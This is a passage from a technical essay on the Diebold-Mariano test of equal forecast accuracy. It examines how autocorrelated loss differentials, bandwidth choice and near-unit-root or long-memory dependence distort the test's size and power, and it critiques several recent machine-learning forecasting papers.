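Economists do work with samples this small. Harvey and colleagues cite four papers that tested fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more, and two others that reported negative variance estimates. The evaluator has to choose how to handle a negative estimate, and the choice affects the test's error rates. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating it as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test rejects automatically. The size can then far exceed 5%, because every negative estimate counts as a significant difference. Treating these cases as non-rejections is safer but reduces power. Falling back on γ̂(0) ignores autocorrelation in the very samples where the evaluator failed to estimate it. For forecasts several steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that Coroneo and Iacone's test, which uses a different variance estimate and wider critical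 values, had the best combination of size and power.

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) compares machine-learning forecasts of Canadian inflation with those from ARIMA, a classical linear time-series model. At the twelve-month horizon there were 45 forecasts, and the h − 1 rule required eleven autocovariances. The DM statistic for ARIMA against XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, was undefined, probably because the variance estimate was negative, although the paper does not report its sign. Agyekum attributes the undefined result to a variance close to zero, but a tiny positive variance would have given a very large statistic, not an undefined one. The comparison left without a test result was the one with the widest gap in accuracy, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 3.32 percentage points for ARIMA and 0.94 for XGBoost.

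### Why a few autocovariances are not enough

The usual way to rule out negative estimates is to give distant autocovariances less weight. Estimators of this kind are called HAC estimators, short for heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent, and the best known is due to the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West. With a bandwidth M, it is

σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − k/M) × γ̂(k)

with k running from 1 to M − 1. If M is 5, the first four autocovariances have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This weighted sum equals the average of squared sums over all stretches of M consecutive deviations from the mean, divided by M (with zeros added beyond both ends of the series). An average of squares cannot be negative.

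The same identity explains why the estimate is usually too small. The estimator measures how much totals over five episodes vary and treats the result as if it held for totals over 200. Correlation between episodes more than four apart never enters, and even nearby correlation counts only in part. For A and B, the true autocovariances give

1 + 2 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.216 + 0.2 × 0.130) = 2.62

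which is exactly the variance inflation for the mean of a five-episode run. The correct factor is 4. With 2.62, the standard error is 0.0343, t is 2.04 and the p-value is about 0.04, so the test rejects the null. Giving the same four autocovariances full weight, as in the original estimator with h = 5, would have led to t = 1.74 and no rejection.

These figures use the true autocovariances. An evaluator has only sample estimates, which are noisy and slightly too small on average, so the expected factor at T = 200 is closer to 2.5. Even with the true autocovariances, a nominal 5% test with M = 5 would reject a true null about 11% of the time, which is much better than 33% but still about double the nominal rate.

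Many users set the number of autocovariances by formula. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule, the whole-number part of 4 × (T/100)^(2/9). For T = 200 episodes this gives four, the same as M = 5. The number grows so slowly with T that the bias also shrinks very slowly, as the table shows for two first-order autoregressions. The sizes in the table are large-sample approximations that ignore the noise in the estimated variance.

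| Episodes | Autocovariances used | Factor at ρ = 0.6 (true: 4) | Size | Factor at ρ = 0.9 (true: 19) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.62 | 11% | 4.26 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 2.96 | 9% | 5.58 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 3.38 | 7% | 8.24 | 20% |

The rule depends only on T, so it is the same whether autocorrelation in the differentials lasts for a few episodes or for fifty. In the earlier example of a shared environment, the autocorrelation was 0.45 at lag one and then faded slowly. With M = 5, the expected factor for that example is 2.63, practically the same as for A and B, so an evaluator who looked only at the HAC standard error could not tell the two cases apart. But the true factor is 10, and the test would reject a true null about 31% of the time.

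Clark simulated several tests of equal accuracy with several HAC estimators. Every test had some size distortion in small samples, though the amount varied. A longer bandwidth reduces the bias of the variance estimate but makes the estimate noisier, which also causes false rejections unless the test uses larger critical values to account for the noise.

### How recent AI papers apply the test

Both habits, setting h = 1 and taking a bandwidth from a formula, appear in 2025 and 2026 papers on machine-learning forecasts. A handful of papers can't establish how common each habit is, but they show how much a reader can recover from what a paper reports.

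If a standard error contains no autocovariances, the reader can at least calculate how much autocorrelation would undo the finding. A significant result stops being significant once the true variance factor exceeds (DM/c)², where c is the critical value, about 1.96 in large samples. For a first-order autoregression, that happens at

ρ = (DM² − c²) / (DM² + c²)

In *Sentiment-Aware Stock Price Prediction with Transformer and LLM-Generated Formulaic Alpha*, Chen and Kawashima (2025) used a language model to write trading formulas and fed the results to several systems that forecast the next day's price. They set h = 1 and applied the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction. They describe their variance estimate as accounting for serial correlation, but under the usual h − 1 rule it includes no autocovariance terms. Agyekum's tests at the one-month horizon also omit these terms, explicitly so in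 the paper's formula. The table gives the break-even values for four of these comparisons.

| Comparison | DM | Break-even variance factor | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agyekum: ARIMA against XGBoost | −2.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Agyekum: ARIMA against a random forest | −3.43 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Chen and Kawashima: Transformer against a random forest, Toyota | −5.12 | 6.8 | 0.74 |
| Chen and Kawashima: Transformer against a convolutional network, Apple | −29.63 | 228 | 0.99 |

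The first result is fragile because an autocorrelation of 0.04 would be hard to notice in 57 monthly forecasts. The second depends on how the errors cluster. The random forest's mean squared error exceeded ARIMA's by 1.86 during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, but the gap was only 0.11 in the disinflation that followed. Large differentials therefore came mostly in one long stretch, which suggests positive autocorrelation, although the published averages are not enough to calculate it. Agyekum tests for autocorrelation in the unemployment and inflation series, but not in the loss differential.

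The Transformer's advantage over the convolutional network for Apple would remain significant under almost any stable autoregression. The Toyota result is less secure than its DM of −5.12 suggests. Chen and Kawashima forecast price levels, and a system that lags behind a rising price can produce forecasts that are too low for weeks at a time, so a ρ above 0.74 is conceivable. They also adjusted their p-values for multiple comparisons, but that doesn't correct for autocorrelation.

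Dividing a mean differential by its DM statistic gives the differential's standard error. For HSBC's stock, the mean squared errors of the Transformer and the random forest both round to 0.0004, and that of Informer, a Transformer variant for long series, is 0.0007. The Transformer's DM statistic is −13.27 against the random forest but only −0.48 against Informer, so the standard error in the Informer comparison must be at least 55 times that in the random forest comparison. With h = 1, only the day-to-day variance of the differentials can produce that gap. Either a single day out of roughly 600 supplied nearly all of Informer's loss, or the two sets of figures come from different runs.

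Papers that use a HAC estimate already correct for some of the autocorrelation. Wu and colleagues compared a frozen neural network with versions that adjust themselves to recent market data. Refreshing the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals gave a DM statistic of −2.78 on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and −2.29 on QQQ, which tracks the Nasdaq-100. With about 1,500 trading days, their rule includes seven autocovariances in the variance estimate. If the loss differentials followed a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.6, correcting for all the autocorrelation would shrink the two statistics to about −2.44 and −2.01, and both would remain significant at the 5% level. With a coefficient of 0.9, they would shrink to about −1.59 and −1.31, and neither would be significant.

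Strong dependence is plausible here because, by default, each day's adjustment uses the 64 most recent input windows and shares 63 of them with the previous day's. If a batch of recent data shifts the network in an unhelpful direction, most of that data is used again the next day. The dependence could then last for weeks, well beyond seven lags.

The bandwidth matters much less in *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*. The paper gives the same formula as Wu and colleagues and states that the result is 5, but for its 2,267 trading days the formula gives 8. The pooled DM statistic is −7.83. With an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.6, using eight autocovariances would change it to about −7.4. Even a full correction for a coefficient of 0.9 would leave it near −4, so a reader can disregard the error, at least as far as serial correlation is concerned.

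The sign of the DM statistic is a problem in both papers. The agentic study defines its differential as the old loss minus the new one, so an improvement should make DM positive, not negative. Wu and colleagues state that a negative DM favours the first method, yet they report a DM of 4.35 for the euro-dollar exchange rate as a significant win for that method. Their accuracy figures for that market, 52.0% against 51.6%, are too close to show which method had the lower loss.

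*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) reports the autocorrelation of the loss differential beside its DM statistics, which none of these four papers does. It compares machine-learning models, a pretrained model called TabPFN and a survey of professional forecasters with a simple autoregressive benchmark for the US economy. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, where optimal forecast errors would be uncorrelated, the lag-one autocorrelation of the differentials ranged from 0.07 to 0.39 between 2007 and 2019. From 2022 to 2025 it ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, though 13 quarters are too few to estimate it well. For unemployment in the earlier period, it ranged from −0.12 for one machine-learning model to 0.60 for the professional forecasters. All these comparisons have a one-quarter horizon, so a DM test with h = 1 would have treated them identically.

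The lag-one autocorrelations in these tables do not always account for the reported DM statistics. Goulet Coulombe also reports each mean differential divided by its ordinary standard deviation. Multiplying that ratio by √T gives the DM statistic one would obtain without serial correlation. For GDP growth and kernel ridge regression, the ratio is 0.44 over 51 quarters, which gives 3.14, but the reported DM is 1.41. This difference implies a variance factor of about 5, whereas a first-order autoregression with the printed autocorrelation of 0.15 would imply 1.35. Either the later autocorrelations are large, as they could be if the gains came mostly in the 2008 recession, or the reported statistic includes some further adjustment. The lag-one autocorrelation alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

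## Why power falls and the test fails near a unit root

With the correct standard error, the comparison of A and B no longer produces too many false findings, but it often misses real differences. Suppose B really is better by 0.07 per episode. To detect this with 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference has to lie 2.80 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the critical value, and another 0.84 so that chance pulls the estimate back below it only 20% of the time. Setting 0.07 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of episodes gives

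T = F × (2.80 × 0.30 / 0.07)² = F × 144

where F is the variance factor. Independent episodes have F = 1, so 144 are enough. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, F is 4 and the evaluator needs 576. The table repeats the calculation for other autocorrelations, keeping the standard deviation at 0.30 and assuming that the evaluator knows the right standard error.

| Autocorrelation ρ | Variance factor F | Episodes for 80% power | Power with 200 episodes |
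|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 144 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 267 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 576 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 9.00 | 1,296 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 19.00 | 2,736 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 39.00 | 5,616 | 8% |

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With a standard error of 0.0424, the test rejects in B's favour only if the observed mean exceeds 0.083, so every such result overstates a true difference of 0.07.

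The required number of episodes grows without limit as ρ approaches one. When ρ equals one, the differentials follow a random walk, and running more episodes makes their average less precise. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the walk starts at the expected value, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.41 for 200 differentials and 0.82 for 800.

### When the dependence lasts as long as the run

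An autoregression with a coefficient of 0.99 is weakly dependent, so in theory the DM test is valid for it. In a run of 200 episodes, however, the autocorrelation between the first and last differentials is still 0.14, and the series looks much like a random walk. Coroneo and Iacone study such cases by writing the loss differential as

d_t = μ + y_t, with y_t = ρ_T × y_{t−1} + u_t

where μ is the expected differential and u_t is a weakly dependent shock. The coefficient depends on the sample size:

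ρ_T = e^(c/T) ≈ 1 + c/T, with c ≤ 0

The assumption that autocorrelation rises as episodes are added is not meant literally. It keeps the length of the dependence a fixed fraction of the run, so that large-sample theory can describe a short run with strong dependence. If c is zero, the series has a unit root. A coefficient of 0.99 corresponds to c = −2 with 200 episodes and c = −20 with 2,000, so the same system can be near a unit root in a short evaluation and far from one in a long one. For A and B, c is about −102.

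What happens to the DM statistic depends on the bandwidth. Suppose M is short compared with the run. The autocorrelation then hardly fades within M lags, so every sample autocovariance in the HAC estimate is close to the sample variance s². The weights in the estimate add up to M, which makes the estimated long-run variance about M × s² and the statistic

DM ≈ √(T/M) × d̄/s

In a weakly dependent series with μ = 0, the ratio d̄/s shrinks as T grows and offsets the factor √(T/M). Near a unit root it does not shrink, because the mean wanders as widely as the series itself. Coroneo and Iacone prove that

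√(M/T) × DM → J̄ / √(∫ J(r)² dr − J̄²)

where J is a continuous-time version of the autoregression, r runs from 0 to 1 over the length of the run, and J̄ is the average of J. The limit is a random quantity that does not depend on μ. The DM statistic therefore grows without bound even if the two systems are equally good.

With T = 200 and M = 5, the factor √(T/M) is 6.3, so |DM| exceeds 1.96 whenever the mean is more than 0.31 sample standard deviations from zero. With T = 2,000, the bandwidth formula that many papers use gives M = 8, and the threshold falls to 0.12 standard deviations. A longer evaluation of two equally good systems is then more likely to produce a false finding of a difference.

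If M is instead a fixed share of T, the estimated variance grows with the variance of the sample mean, so the statistic stays bounded even when μ differs from zero. The sample mean is μ plus the average of y_t, and that average grows in proportion to √T while μ stays fixed, so the effect of μ on the statistic shrinks toward zero as T grows. The test also still produces too many false findings, because the statistic's limiting distribution has much thicker tails than the one used to compute the usual fixed-smoothing critical values.

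For dependence that is strong but fades well within the run, Coroneo and Iacone use

ρ_T = 1 + c/T^α, with c < 0 and α between 0 and 1

where a larger α brings the coefficient closer to one. The sample mean is still approximately normal, but its long-run standard deviation grows in proportion to T^α. The expected value of DM, which determines the power, therefore grows only in proportion to

√T / T^α = T^(1/2 − α)

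Under ordinary weak dependence, α is zero and doubling the expected statistic takes four times as many episodes. It takes 16 times as many at α = 0.25 and about 1,000 times as many at α = 0.4. When α is 0.5 or higher, adding episodes doesn't increase the expected statistic.

This result also requires a suitable bandwidth. If M is much shorter than T^α, the statistic again grows without bound under the null. When c is −1, T^α equals 1/(1 − ρ_T), which is 10 for a coefficient of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. For the version of the test based on a periodogram, which measures how much of the variation in a series occurs at each frequency, the number of low frequencies m must be small compared with T^(1 − α). Coroneo and Iacone prove that the periodogram version is then approximately normal, and conjecture that the HAC version is too when M is long enough.

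Preinerstorfer and Pötscher (2013), in *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, reached a similar conclusion for a fixed sample size. They showed that in regressions with stationary errors, tests with autocorrelation corrections typically have either a size of one or a worst-case power of zero. Size means the highest false-positive rate over all the forms of autocorrelation that the model allows. For a mean, the reason is that as the coefficient of a stationary autoregression approaches one, a run of fixed length becomes almost constant around a random level, like the coin-toss series with the faster server, and the test almost always rejects. They also proposed an adjustment that avoids the problem in many regression settings.

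### How soon the trouble starts

Coroneo and Iacone simulated two flawed forecasters of a series

y_t = a + x_{t−1} + e_t, with x_t = φ × x_{t−1} + ε_t

where x is an observable predictor and the two noise terms e_t and ε_t are independent with variance 1. (Here y_t is the series to be forecast.) One forecaster uses the predictor but omits the constant a, so its error is a + e_t. The other knows the constant but ignores the predictor, so its error is x_{t−1} + e_t. With squared-error loss, the differential is

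d_t = a² − x²_{t−1} + 2(a − x_{t−1}) × e_t

and its expected value is a² − 1/(1 − φ²). Choosing a² = 1/(1 − φ²) makes the two equally accurate. Subtracting 1 from that value of a² gives the first forecaster an advantage of 1 at every φ.

The coefficient φ belongs to the predictor, not to the loss differential. The square of x follows an autoregression with coefficient φ², and the last term of d_t adds uncorrelated noise. When the forecasters are equally accurate, the autocorrelation of d_t at lag k is

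φ^(2k) / (5 − 4φ²)

At φ = 0.9 this is 0.57 × 0.81^k, similar to the 0.5 × 0.9^k in the earlier example of a shared environment. The table combines this formula with rejection rates from the simulation for 100 forecasts, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. M = 4 is the whole-number part of T^(1/3), and M = 100 uses the whole sample. All the tests use fixed-smoothing critical values, which are larger than 1.96.

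| φ | Lag-one autocorrelation of d_t if equally accurate | Equal accuracy, M = 4 | Unequal accuracy, M = 4 | Equal accuracy, M = 100 | Unequal accuracy, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 5.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.34 | 17.1% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
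| 0.95 | 0.65 | 44.7% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 76.0% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 43.9% |

With M = 4, the rejection rate under unequal accuracy falls to 18.3% at φ = 0.85 and then rises to 75.5%. During this rise, the test rejects just as often when the forecasters are equally accurate, so power has not recovered. Even at φ = 0.85, where the lag-one autocorrelation is only 0.34, a rejection is almost equally likely whether or not the forecasters differ in accuracy, so it provides hardly any evidence of a difference.

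At φ = 0.9 the test rejects a true null more often than a false one, probably because the differentials are skewed. When x stays near zero for most of a run, d_t varies little around a positive value and DM is large and positive, favouring the forecaster who ignores the predictor. Giving the other forecaster a real advantage makes DM less extreme in such runs, so the two-sided test rejects less often. Some of the remaining rejections presumably favour the wrong forecaster.

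Power falls both because the differentials are dependent and because they vary more. As φ rises from 0 to 0.85, the advantage stays at 1, but the standard deviation of d_t rises from 2.4 to 7.1. With that higher standard deviation and 100 forecasts, the test would detect the advantage only about 29% of the time even if the differentials were independent. With the dependence and a correct standard error, power would be about 11%.

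Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 forecasts reduced false positives only slightly. With M set to T^(1/3), the false-positive rate fell from 30.7% to 25.9% at φ = 0.9 and from 79.8% to 76.0% at φ = 0.99. The most cautious setting, a periodogram with m = 1, lowered the rate for 100 forecasts to 9.2% at φ = 0.9, but the rate was still 32% at φ = 0.99. This setting also reduced power to 58% even at φ = 0, where the other settings in the table reach 88% or more. Coroneo and Iacone add that choosing the bandwidth automatically from the data would avoid the worst results but not solve the problem.

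### Why a bad benchmark can be hard to beat

A naive benchmark, such as a constant forecast or an agent that always takes the same action, can make the loss differential strongly autocorrelated even if the new system's losses are not.

Coroneo and Iacone illustrate this with euro area inflation. They compared forecasts from a first-order autoregression with two benchmarks, a constant 2% (the inflation target) and a rolling average of the previous ten years. The evaluation covered the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020 and horizons of one to eight quarters. One quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 0.135 for the autoregression, 0.970 for the rolling average and 1.418 for the constant. The autoregression's losses had a lag-one autocorrelation of −0.09, but the loss differential between it and the constant had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.86. The differential's first four autocorrelations alone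 imply a variance factor of 5.5, so the 44 quarters were equivalent to at most about eight independent ones.

The results of the DM test depended on the bandwidth. Against the rolling average one quarter ahead, the statistic was 3.67 with m = 12, which is significant at the 5% level, but 1.74 with m = 2, which is not. With m = 1 or m = 2, no difference from either benchmark was significant at the 5% level at any horizon. Coroneo and Iacone disregard the results for large m because of the risk of false findings, and suspect that the test failed to reject at short horizons because its power was low. Low power is a plausible explanation, since the rolling average's mean squared error was seven times the autoregression's.

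They also make the stronger claim that a good forecast may be harder to distinguish from a poor competitor than from one that is nearly as good. The inflation results don't demonstrate this. The constant was the worse benchmark one quarter ahead, but the statistic against it was larger at every bandwidth but one.

The reversal can still happen, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the target is x_{t−1} + e_t, with φ = 0.95, noise of variance 1 and T = 100. A good forecaster predicts x_{t−1}. One rival adds 0.5 to that forecast, and another always predicts zero, the long-run mean.

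- The rival that is 0.5 too high has a mean squared error 0.25 above the good forecaster's. The differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 1, so DM is typically about √100 × 0.25 / 1 = 2.5.
- The rival that predicts zero has a mean squared error 10.3 above the good forecaster's. The long-run standard deviation of the differentials is about 64, so DM is typically about √100 × 10.3 / 64 = 1.6.

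The constant forecast is harder to reject even though it is worse by a margin 41 times as large. As φ approaches one, its expected disadvantage, 1/(1 − φ²), grows without limit, but the long-run standard deviation grows faster, roughly as the disadvantage to the power 1.5. The typical DM statistic therefore falls towards zero.

Diebold regarded extreme persistence as a sign of poor forecasting, and wrote that a forecast error with a unit root takes serial correlation "to the extreme". He also argued that persistent components may cancel when one forecast's loss is subtracted from the other's, but this doesn't apply to the inflation example, because only the benchmarks had persistent losses.

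Coroneo and Iacone accept Diebold's description but reply that naive benchmarks are commonly used and were not designed to be optimal. They say that using the test on such benchmarks may be an "abuse", but that a test should ideally be robust to it, and this one is not. In practice the disagreement is small, because they too recommend that evaluators keep using the test, provided they take seriously Diebold's advice to check the loss differential first.

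### Unit-root tests as a warning

Coroneo and Iacone suggest testing for a unit root, and they use the augmented Dickey-Fuller test. It regresses the change d_t − d_{t−1} on the previous level d_{t−1} and a few earlier changes. In a stable series, a high level tends to be followed by a fall, so the coefficient on the level is negative, whereas with a unit root it is zero. The test rejects the unit root at 5% significance if the t-statistic for this coefficient is below about −2.9.

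For the differentials against the constant 2% forecast, the unit-root test statistic ranged from −1.35 to −2.63 over the eight horizons, so the test never rejected a unit root at the 5% level. Against the rolling average, it rejected at two of the eight horizons. But failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that there is one. The test also failed to reject for the autoregression's errors two quarters ahead, even though their autocorrelations fade fairly quickly, from 0.69 at lag one to 0.38 at lag two. Coroneo and Iacone attribute this to low power.

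A unit-root test with low power warns too often, which is the safer kind of error. Rejections are more likely to mislead, because rejecting a unit root rules out the worst case but does not show that the bandwidth is adequate. For 200 episodes with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the Dickey-Fuller statistic is typically near −3.4, so the test usually rejects the unit root. Yet in the earlier calculations, a DM test with M = 5 rejected a true null about 35% of the time in this case. For A and B, the Dickey-Fuller statistic would be around −7, a decisive rejection, even though a standard error without autocovariances gives a false-positive rate of 33%.

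Noise in the differential makes the unit-root test more likely to give false reassurance by rejecting a unit root that is present. Suppose d_t is a random walk plus independent noise, and the noise has ten times the standard deviation of each step. Most of each change is noise that the next change reverses, so the series appears to return to a fixed mean. The test regression must include many earlier changes to correct for this. Ng and Perron (2001), in *Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests*, note that the standard selection criteria, AIC and BIC, tend to include very few in such cases, and propose modified criteria. Coroneo and Iacone chose the number by BIC, so their non-rejections are more trustworthy as warnings than their few rejections are as reassurance.

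Another option is the KPSS test, which takes stationarity rather than a unit root as its null hypothesis. *Testing Predictability in the Presence of Persistent Errors* (2024) applies it to a published regression that predicts growth in the US housing market from the share of residential investment in GDP. The KPSS statistic for the regression errors was 0.981, above the 1% critical value of 0.739, so the test rejected stationarity. A rejection is a clear warning, but the statistic uses an estimate of the long-run variance, so it is also sensitive to the choice of bandwidth. A very long bandwidth can hide a unit root, and a short one can make a stable but persistent series appear nonstationary.

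An evaluator can also measure the false-positive rate by simulating series with no effect and the same persistence as the data. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) does this for a HAC test of whether warming is accelerating. The nominal 5% test rejected a true null 7.5% of the time when the errors were independent and 31% when their autocorrelation was 0.95. The paper then corrects its tests using an ARMA(1,1) model of the errors, which can also represent an autoregression plus noise.

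The correction depends on estimated persistence, which tends to be too low in short runs. With 200 episodes and a true coefficient of 0.95, the average estimate is about 0.93. This small error lowers the variance factor from 39 to 28, so critical values simulated from the fitted model would usually be too small.

### Tests for stronger dependence

Some tests replace the assumption of weak dependence with a specific model of strong dependence. In one such model, long memory, the autocorrelation at lag k falls in proportion to k^(2δ − 1), where the memory parameter δ lies between 0 and 0.5. At δ = 0.2, the autocorrelation at lag 100 is still a quarter of that at lag 10, whereas in a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 it would be less than a ten-thousandth of that at lag 10. The autocovariances of a long-memory series add up to infinity, so the long-run variance does not exist,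 and the standard error of the mean shrinks only in proportion to T^(δ − 1/2). At δ = 0.2, halving the standard error takes about ten times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under weak dependence.

Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, proved that, except at one special value of δ, the false-positive rate of the HAC-based DM test approaches 100% in such series as the sample grows. In simulations with 50 observations and δ = 0.4, the rate was already about 65%. Fixed-smoothing critical values lowered it to about 40%.

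They also worked out when a loss differential inherits long memory from the series being forecast. Under squared error, a biased forecast adds to the differential a term equal to the bias times a persistent series, which keeps its full memory. If both forecasts are unbiased, only squares and products of the series remain, and these have less memory. For example, if the target and both forecasts have δ = 0.3 and no common persistent component, the differential has δ = 0.1 when the forecasts are unbiased and δ = 0.3 when they have different biases.

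Kruse and colleagues compared two remedies that both estimate δ from the low frequencies of the differential. One rescales the mean by T^(1/2 − δ) instead of √T and uses normal critical values. The other keeps the usual statistic but uses critical values that depend on δ. Rescaling had more power, but the δ-dependent critical values controlled false findings better. Both methods were already usable at 250 observations. However, when the simulated series also contained an autoregression with coefficient 0.6, both rejected too rarely at that sample size, because the autoregression looks like additional long memory.

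In their application, which had 4,883 trading days, they tested whether adding the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, improved forecasts of S&P 500 volatility over the next month. The improvement was significant under the usual DM tests but, in most cases, not under the long-memory versions. The VIX overestimates volatility on average, which makes it the kind of biased forecast that transmits memory. Treating sudden price jumps separately, however, still improved short-horizon forecasts significantly under the long-memory tests.

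Coroneo and Iacone consider long memory a reasonable model for a sample of that size but not for the moderate samples typical of economic forecasting. The memory parameter δ is estimated less precisely in smaller samples, which supports their view. In the application, the estimate used about 250 low frequencies and had a standard error of 0.03. With 200 episodes, the same rule gives 31 frequencies and a standard error of about 0.09. Raising δ by two standard errors, from 0 to 0.18, multiplies the term T^δ in the standard error of the mean by 2.6. An evaluator with 200 episodes can run the test, but the result will depend heavily on a poorly estimated δ.

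Müller (2014), in *HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series*, assumed instead that the slow movements of the series resemble those of a stationary first-order autoregression with normal shocks, whose coefficient may be arbitrarily close to one. He derived tests that are valid under that assumption. Sun (2014), in *Comment on "HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series"*, suggested the simpler alternative of keeping the usual statistic, calculating a confidence interval for the persistence, and using the largest critical value that any persistence in the interval would require.

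Sun simulated all these tests for the mean of 200 observations, the same number as in the comparison of A and B. The table shows false-positive rates for first-order autoregressions. The tests in the fixed-smoothing columns are comparable to periodogram tests with m = 6 and m = 24, and those in the other two columns use the same number of low-frequency terms as the test with m = 6.

| Autocorrelation | Fixed-smoothing, m = 6 | Fixed-smoothing, m = 24 | Sun | Müller |
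|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 14.8% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.9 | 13.3% | 39.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 25.8% | 55.3% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 63.0% | 81.6% | 7.9% | 4.5% |

Coroneo and Iacone write that Müller's method needs more data than forecast evaluations usually have. That may well be true for 44 quarters, but 200 observations were enough to control false findings in Sun's simulations. Müller's tests are more vulnerable to a wrong model than to a short sample. Sun points out that Müller's simulations show considerable over-rejection when the series is an autoregression plus noise, a form that a shared environment or a naive benchmark can produce. When the series had strong cycles, most of the tests, including Müller's, rejected far too rarely. Sun also found that Müller's tests controlled false findings slightly better but lost some power.

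A and B don't need these specialised tests. At an autocorrelation of 0.7, the fixed-smoothing test with m = 6 has a false-positive rate of 5.8%, and at 0.6 the rate should be closer to 5%. If the autocorrelation were 0.95, Sun's or Müller's test would keep the false-positive rate near 5%, but even an evaluator who knew the exact standard error would detect a difference of 0.07 only 8% of the time. No choice of test can fix that, so the evaluator would need a much longer run or, if the systems and their surroundings can be reset, several separate episode streams that do not share a slow drift.

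## Better variance estimates and critical values

At an autocorrelation of 0.6, as in the comparison of A and B, the usual HAC test needs both a longer bandwidth and larger critical values to bring its false-positive rate close to 5%. With a longer bandwidth but the usual critical value of 1.96, it still produces too many false positives.

### Why a longer bandwidth needs larger critical values

The Newey-West estimate with bandwidth M reflects how much totals over M consecutive episodes vary. A short bandwidth misses some of the correlation between episodes, which makes the estimate too small. A longer one reduces this bias but makes the estimate more variable, because the run contains fewer separate stretches of that length. For example, a run of 200 episodes contains 40 separate stretches of five episodes, but only about ten stretches of 19 episodes.

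Lazarus, Lewis and Stock (2021), in *The Size-Power Tradeoff in HAR Inference*, measure this noise with an approximation that goes back to the statistician John Tukey. It treats the estimate as if it were an ordinary sample variance with ν degrees of freedom. For the triangular weights of Newey and West, known as the Bartlett kernel,

ν = 1.5 × T / M

and the standard deviation of the estimate is √(2/ν) times its average. With T = 200, a bandwidth of 5 gives 60 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 18%. A bandwidth of 19 gives about 16 degrees of freedom and 36%.

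The noise matters because the denominator of the DM statistic contains the square root of the variance estimate. With 16 degrees of freedom, the estimate falls to half its average or less in about one run in twenty, which makes the statistic at least 41% larger. Overestimates shrink the statistic, but large values are still more common than under a normal distribution. The critical value of 1.96 is therefore correct only if the evaluator knows the long-run variance.

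The table gives large-sample approximations, assuming A and B are equally good. Its sizes include the noise in the variance estimate, which the earlier calculations left out.

| Bandwidth M | Average variance factor (true: 4) | Standard deviation of the estimate | Size with 1.96 | Fixed-smoothing critical value | Size with that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 18% | 12% | 2.03 | 11% |
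| 10 | 3.0 | 26% | 10% | 2.11 | 8% |
| 19 | 3.2 | 36% | 10% | 2.25 | 6% |
| 40 | 3.0 | 52% | 13% | 2.57 | 6% |

With a critical value of 1.96, no bandwidth brings the test's size near 5%, and increasing the bandwidth beyond a certain point makes the size worse. The average factor also stops rising, because each sample autocovariance is slightly too small and a longer bandwidth adds up more of them.

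### Fixed-smoothing theory

The larger critical values in the table come from a theory by Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005). Older theory assumes that M becomes a negligible share of T as the sample grows. The variance estimate then converges to the true value and the statistic to a normal distribution, whichever bandwidth the evaluator picked. Kiefer and Vogelsang instead hold b = M/T fixed. The estimate then remains random however large the sample, and its randomness becomes part of the statistic's limiting distribution.

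That distribution would be useless if it depended on the unknown autocovariances. It doesn't, because in large samples the true long-run standard deviation multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the statistic and cancels. Only b and the kernel remain, so one formula covers every weakly dependent series. For the Bartlett kernel and a two-sided 5% test, the critical value is

c(b) = 1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

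The critical value depends on b, the bandwidth divided by the sample size. It is the normal value of 1.96 when b is zero and rises to 4.81 when the bandwidth equals the sample size. An evaluator finds the critical value by entering b into the formula.

For M = 19 and T = 200, b is 0.095 and the critical value is 2.25. Noise in the variance estimate would alone require about 2.12. The rest compensates for the bias from measuring deviations from the sample mean. *HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) points out that normal critical values do not account for this bias.

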